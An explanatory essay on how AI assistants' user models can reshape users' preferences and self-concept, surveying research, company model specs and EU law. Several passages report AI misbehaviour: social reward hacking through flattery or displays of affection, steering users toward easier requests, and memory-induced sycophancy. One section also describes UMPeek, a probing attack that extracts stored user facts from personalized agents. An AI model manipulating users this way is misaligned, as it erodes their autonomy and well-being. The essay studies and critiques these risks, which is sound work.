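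Another practical difficulty is that asking people what they prefer can change their answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers asked people to choose between paths in a simple task and reworded the question to encourage one way of judging them. In one case, the new wording significantly shifted people's choices towards a way of judging the researchers had not intended. So when an assistant asks a user whether she is happy with how she has changed, its wording may affect her reply.

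*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds directly on the DR-MDP work and includes reflective endorsement among its requirements. It defines endorsement by whether the person's final self would reject what happened, so this requirement on its own has the same weakness as final reward. Partly for this reason, the paper combines it with limits on influence itself.

### Limits on how a system influences people

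Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard influence as a normal part of life that a system should keep within bounds. One of their bounds compares the user's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

Here *d* is some measure of distance between preferences. The system must keep Δ below one limit at every step and the sum of Δ over all steps below a second limit.

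The formula's result depends heavily on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open, though they suggest minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education. An assistant that takes over a student's writing changes her a great deal compared with a tutor, but hardly at all compared with other assistants that also write everything. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two extremes could leave the average unchanged and pass.

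Another of their requirements seems more useful in the student's case. When a system is unsure what someone wants, it should favour actions that preserve their ability to shape their own future. A student who can write unaided can still let an assistant do it, but one who never learned can't easily choose to write without one. The system therefore has a reason to coach her, whichever of her values are correct.

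Another approach is to look at how the change came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, sets out criteria for when an AI has distorted someone's value judgements. A change of position doesn't count as distortion if the user thinks about the AI's view, works it into her own and feels that the result represents her. It also doesn't count if the AI helps her put values she already held into words, or corrects a factual mistake her view depended on.

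These distinctions work well for an argument about ethics, and they let an assistant change someone's mind honestly, but they are less helpful with the student. She stopped writing unaided and after a month no longer cared about it, though nobody had persuaded her that it was unimportant. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in any single conversation, and she might well feel that her new attitude is her own. The man with the emails could become dependent on reassurance in the same way. Reviewers can find bad arguments and pressure by judging conversations, but they would have to compare the user with how she was months earlier to detect a habit.

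### Weighing past and future selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of selves. The present self makes the decision on behalf of all of them, so it should give some weight to what each one values. Suppose the man who would rather stay childless values that life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. If he gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, parenthood is worth

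$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 128 = 38$$

to him now. Staying childless is worth 12, since his values wouldn't change. For the man whose values would collapse, the same weights put parenthood at 99, below the 120 for staying childless. Pettigrew allows a nudge only if it does better on this kind of weighted score both before and after the decision.

The test gives a sensible answer in the second case. In the first, it allows the government to nudge a man towards adoption when he would rather remain childless, unless he gives his future self less than about 3% of the weight. Pettigrew had called the same verdict wrong when Thaler and Sunstein's test produced it.

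For the student, coaching is worth 5 whatever the weights. If her original self gets a weight *w*, taking over is worth 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 7*w*. The assistant should therefore coach if *w* is above four-sevenths and take over if it is below. For example, taking over is worth 3.75 when *w* is three-quarters and 5.5 when the weights are equal.

Pettigrew argues that people owe at least some weight to all their past and future selves, except those with morally abhorrent values. They may owe more to a past self that made sacrifices for them, and may give less to a future self in whom they don't recognise themselves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a summary of his book for Open for Debate, he admits that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". Many people have never settled on any weights.

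Pettigrew was writing about governments, which can't adjust a nudge to each citizen every day. A capable assistant might be able to. Even if the student's original self keeps three-quarters of the weight, taking over has the higher weighted total once her new self would score it above 14. A system that maximized this total would therefore have an incentive to make the user extremely pleased with it. Weights can make a trade-off between selves explicit, but they don't prevent a system from creating a self whose preferences change the result.

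### What a good assistant would do

If no set of preferences makes a satisfactory target, developers could instead align a system with the norms of its role, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes. On this view, a general assistant should try to be a good assistant, which takes more than satisfying the user's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list some of the things a good assistant does. It doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one part of life carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It leaves room for someone's values to grow and change, without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train systems in roughly this way, since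 raters mostly judge whether a chatbot's answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they personally like them.

Roles settle some cases that preferences can't. A tutor who writes a pupil's essays has failed as a tutor, even if the pupil is pleased, and a ghostwriter who insists on giving lessons has failed too. But a general assistant can fill either role, sometimes both on the same day. When the student says in week five that she no longer wants coaching, the assistant has to decide whether she is ending the lessons or having the sort of lapse a tutor should help her through. The norm against manipulation doesn't settle this, and applying it requires telling manipulation from legitimate influence, a distinction Carroll and colleagues found hard to specify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of norms, and think society will have to decide collectively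 what it expects of assistants.

One proposal would remove a system's incentive to change what users ask for. A system designed to maximize its score across all its tasks has a reason to steer people towards instructions that are easier to satisfy. Under the proposal, the system would compare outcomes only when the sequence of instructions is the same, and would have no preference between one sequence and another. It would then have no reason to turn a student's request for writing lessons into a request for essays. Nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. It also wouldn't prevent accidental influence, so the student could still lose interest in writing even if the system gained nothing from it.

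### Alignment within a relationship

The coaching example treats the assistant as a tool with side effects. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this view leaves out too much when people talk to a system every day and may grow fond of it. The paper defines *socioaffective alignment* as aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user's emotional and social life affect each other. Hannah Rose Kirk also led the four-week trial in which warmth affected people more than memory did.

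Kirk and colleagues are particularly concerned about "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, the system exploits its relationship with the user. It might use flattery or displays of affection to get longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without the system intending it or the user noticing.

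Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas within one person's life. The first is whether an assistant should give people what they want now or challenge them for the sake of what they might become. The second is how people can make their own choices when the relationship keeps reshaping what they want, which overlaps with the question of authenticity. The third is how to benefit from AI companionship without neglecting other people. The researchers link these dilemmas to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection to others).

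Needs might be a steadier target than preferences, since people in general share them and an assistant probably can't change them much. An assistant that aimed to meet the student's needs would have a reason to keep coaching her, because writing well is a form of competence. But autonomy is also a need, and it includes being free to give something up. Kirk and colleagues don't say which need should take priority. They call for studies of real people's everyday conversations with AI, and for tools that help users notice patterns they wouldn't approve of. Such a tool might simply show the student in week five what she had asked for in week one, and let her decide whether she still wanted it.

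## Ways to keep user models open to correction

Reminding the student in week five of what she asked for in week one might help her notice that she has changed. Safeguards at other points in the loop limit what the system infers, how it uses its inferences, how users respond to them, or what it learns from those responses. Researchers have tested some of these, but mostly as ways to protect privacy or improve answers rather than to prevent looping.

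### Limiting what the system infers

Companies can forbid an assistant to store certain kinds of information, but the assistant may still store it. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless users explicitly asked it to. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of participants, although participants rarely asked ChatGPT explicitly to remember anything. The 35% figure is rough because GPT-4o sorted the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

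Users can also reveal less. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if that information is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting.

The researchers took about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory, showed GPT-4o each one beside its rewritten version, and asked which attributed less to the user's own actions. GPT-4o chose the rewritten version 94.4% of the time when a fine-tuned model had done the rewriting, and every time when the model had instead seen ten examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers made the same comparison and got 100% and 95.8%. They also judged that about nine in ten rewritten messages still got an equally useful answer. The researchers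 report that over 94% of the rewritten messages prevented attribution, meaning that they no longer tied the information to the user, but the test measured only whether they attributed less than the originals.

But they did not check what ChatGPT would have saved from the reworded messages. A message can be less personal than the original and still reveal private information about the user. For example, someone who asks about quitting cannabis on five nights in a row probably has a personal reason, even if none of the messages mention one.

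The tool would help the man with the emails even less, since the assistant inferred his anxiety from a pattern of requests. Even if he made each request impersonal, he would still have asked for four checks in a week. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, a 2026 study of users' reactions, separates inference from memory because inference goes beyond what people have stated. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), users had particular trouble managing information that the system had inferred.

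### Using memory only where it helps

An assistant can keep an inference without using it in every answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by how much they should matter to a given request. A taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may be relevant to ordering dinner, where a vegetarian's diet always matters.

Models often get this wrong. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that models gave more attention to stored memories than to the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length. ("Attention" here measures how heavily a network weights each part of its input, and is an imperfect guide to what determined the answer.) Memory also made the models' language more sycophantic, as the short profiles did in Jain and colleagues' tests. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for a failure closer to looping, in which a system keeps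 reinforcing a preference the user has already had enough of.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and compared pairs of answers to questions they had actually asked. In each pair, a model had written one answer with access to memories about the participant and the other without. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

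| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers chose questions where memory changed the answer a lot, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. Still, people liked the answers without memory about as much as those with it, which is striking because the memories were their own.

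The researchers then trained a *reward model*, a program that scores answers and that developers can use to train an assistant. It predicts which of the two answers a person will prefer:

$$P(\text{prefers the answer with memory}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i x_i\Big)$$

Each *x* is a score on one feature, such as how relevant the memories are or how much an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from people's choices, and σ converts the total into a probability. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose choices were not in its training data. Always guessing "without memory" would have been right 55.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2, as a judge, was right 58.1% of the time. There may be little room for improvement, because people who repeated the task three days later kept their strong preferences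 only 73.9% of the time.

People chose the answer with memory in 45.0% of these comparisons, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2% when the researchers combined its verdicts from both orders of presentation. A developer who trained an assistant using a judge like this would probably get one that personalizes more than its users want.

Nobody has yet used the new reward model to train an assistant. Its largest weights are on more headings and greater length, so it partly predicts people's taste in formatting. Encouragingly, it also learned that people dislike unwarranted assumptions. But the man with the emails may well prefer the soothing answer, and a reward model trained on his choices would then favour giving him more soothing answers.

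### Expiry and re-testing

Developers could delete inferences after a while or re-test them. As protections against looping, both are still mostly proposals, but the cycling example gives a rough idea of what they might achieve. In the slow-revising version, the user's interest rose from 0.5 to about 0.71. If the assistant had deleted its estimate after five rounds and stopped suggesting rides, her interest would have reached only 0.61. If it had kept the estimate but acted on it only every other round, her interest would have settled near 0.66.

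Letting an estimate expire limits the change in the user but doesn't undo it. A new estimate based on the user's recent behaviour would start at 0.61, which would be correct by then.

To re-test an inference, the assistant has to stop acting on it for a while. It could handle one in five of the man's emails without the note and see whether he asks for reassurance. This would be less likely to give him the idea that he is anxious than asking him whether he is. The test would work best early on, since after six months he might ask for reassurance because he was used to getting it. It would also help to keep the original evidence with each note, because "Asked for four email checks in his first week at a new job" is much easier to reconsider than "anxious".

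### Showing users their profile

Chen and colleagues, who trained probes to read users' traits from a network's activations, also built a display of the probes' estimates. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reports how people reacted when they could see and change the chatbot's estimates of their demographics. Some were surprised that it had a model of them. Nine participants found the display engaging and interesting, seven said it made the system more transparent, and five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred. One participant said that if the model was always there, they would "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

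These reactions are a good reason to let people see and change a user model, but they don't show whether seeing it changed how anyone saw themselves. If the later re-analysis of the probes is right, a dashboard can also display a confident estimate based on little more than someone's vocabulary.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025) tested a later display that shows the chatbot's traits instead of the user's. Participants wrote instructions for a custom chatbot, and the display showed the personality predicted from the network's activations. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, so they had plenty to learn from the display. Seeing it increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their chatbots. If dashboards for user models worked the same way, people might feel more comfortable with their profiles without correcting them more often.

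One objection to showing people their profiles is that a profile is itself a label. Users know it comes from their own behaviour and will often find it plausible, so it easily meets both conditions from the advertising experiments.

It would be better for the man's profile to describe what the assistant does, which he can judge for himself, than to make claims about his character. Instead of "anxious", it could read "Extra reassurance when checking emails: on", with a switch beside it. Hiding the profile would only take away his chance to correct it.

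Showing users the evidence behind a label can help them correct it, but it may also lead them to accept it. If the man reads that the assistant based its treatment of him on four requests in one week, he can explain that he had just started a new job. But the reminder might also lead him to apply the label to himself, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict. Listing other explanations beside the evidence and giving the note an end date could reduce this risk.

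Stating uncertainty may help, but a percentage is a poor way to do it. "Anxious: 60%" could mean that the system is 60% sure or that the user is fairly anxious, and the user might read it the second way. A note such as "This is a guess from one week of messages" is clearer. It still may not do much, since people who trusted a mood gauge with random readings made excuses for its mistakes. Researchers could test this by treating all participants the same way, showing different groups differently worded notes, and hiding the note from one group.

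### Auditing what the system has learned

Outsiders can sometimes work out what a system has recorded about someone from how the system behaves. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built a method called UMPeek to show that this is a privacy risk. In their setup, an AI agent deals with other people for its user, and an attacker can only send the agent ordinary requests.

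Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet, and the agent suggests only vegetarian places. UMPeek hypothesizes that the agent's user model lists the user as a vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice, then changes the task, perhaps by asking the agent to arrange catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy one counts against it. UMPeek accepts a claim only if it has enough support and nothing has contradicted it.

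The researchers scored each method from 0 to 1 with F1, which combines the share of the method's claims that were right with the share of the stored facts it found. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 and the best of seven other methods scored 0.100. Much of UMPeek's advantage came from choosing each question based on earlier answers. In a smaller comparison with about 15 follow-up questions each, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a version with a fixed list of questions scored 0.281.

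It also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, averaging a score of 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the next best method. That test used invented users and only 20 facts per service, and the researchers knew the service had kept all of them.

An auditor could use the same technique to check whether an assistant still acts on a note that its user has deleted. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the technique would need to be more accurate first. On the commercial services, only half of its claims were correct, so an auditor would raise many false alarms. Some defences against attack would presumably also make a system harder to audit.

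UMPeek would also miss part of what happened to the man with the emails, because his assistant left out risks and UMPeek doesn't count omissions as evidence. To find the omissions, an auditor would have to compare the answers he got with those the same assistant gives without his note.

A company needs a control group to establish whether the man had changed, because even a perfect audit of the note couldn't show that. It could randomly choose a small share of users, withhold inferred traits from their assistants while keeping facts such as a nut allergy, and compare these users' later choices and self-descriptions with everyone else's. People often preferred answers without memory, so the control group might lose very little.

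### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) suggests several ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". That edition also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, discourages behaviour that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI commits to serving users' benefit, not revenue or time on the site that does them no good.

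The latest update to OpenAI's Model Spec, from August 2026, adds guidance on relationships with teenagers and on "false or unsupported premises". OpenAI's summary of the changes doesn't mention premises that the assistant has formed about its own user, or gradual changes in how users see themselves. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the document. Such tests can only check for behaviour that the document covers.

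Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more direct about assumptions. It asks Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want, and not to guess that someone is a minor from inconclusive evidence. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to avoid encouraging reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Using reflective endorsement as a test has the same weakness that Pettigrew found in Thaler and Sunstein's test, since a user whose values have changed may endorse whatever changed them.

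The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This is a good test for manipulation, but the man's assistant would pass it, because it could openly tell him that it had been reassuring him. Every answer might also have been kind and reasonable. Like the Model Spec, the constitution is easier to apply to a single conversation than to the effect of months of conversations on someone's self-concept.

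### EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". These aspects include preferences, interests and behaviour, so many user models will count as profiling. The regulation lets people ask for a copy of their data and have inaccurate data corrected. In some cases they can also have data erased or object to the profiling.

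Opinions about a person can count as personal data too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Nowak* case that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A saved note that a user needs reassurance would probably count as well. It is less clear how the rules apply to activations, which exist only while the network is running. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, and a decision to use a gentler tone is unlikely to have such effects.

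The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect, but only where it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would be hard to apply when someone has slowly come to depend on honest, friendly answers. The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they don't apply to an assistant that infers anxiety from the wording of an email.

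None of these rules mentions self-concept. The right to correction works badly for a self-confirming user model because it applies to inaccurate data, and the man's note may have become accurate by the time he reads it. The right to a copy could help him more, because he could compare a note from his first week with one from his sixth month. But a company only has to hand over what it still holds, and its system may have overwritten the first note.
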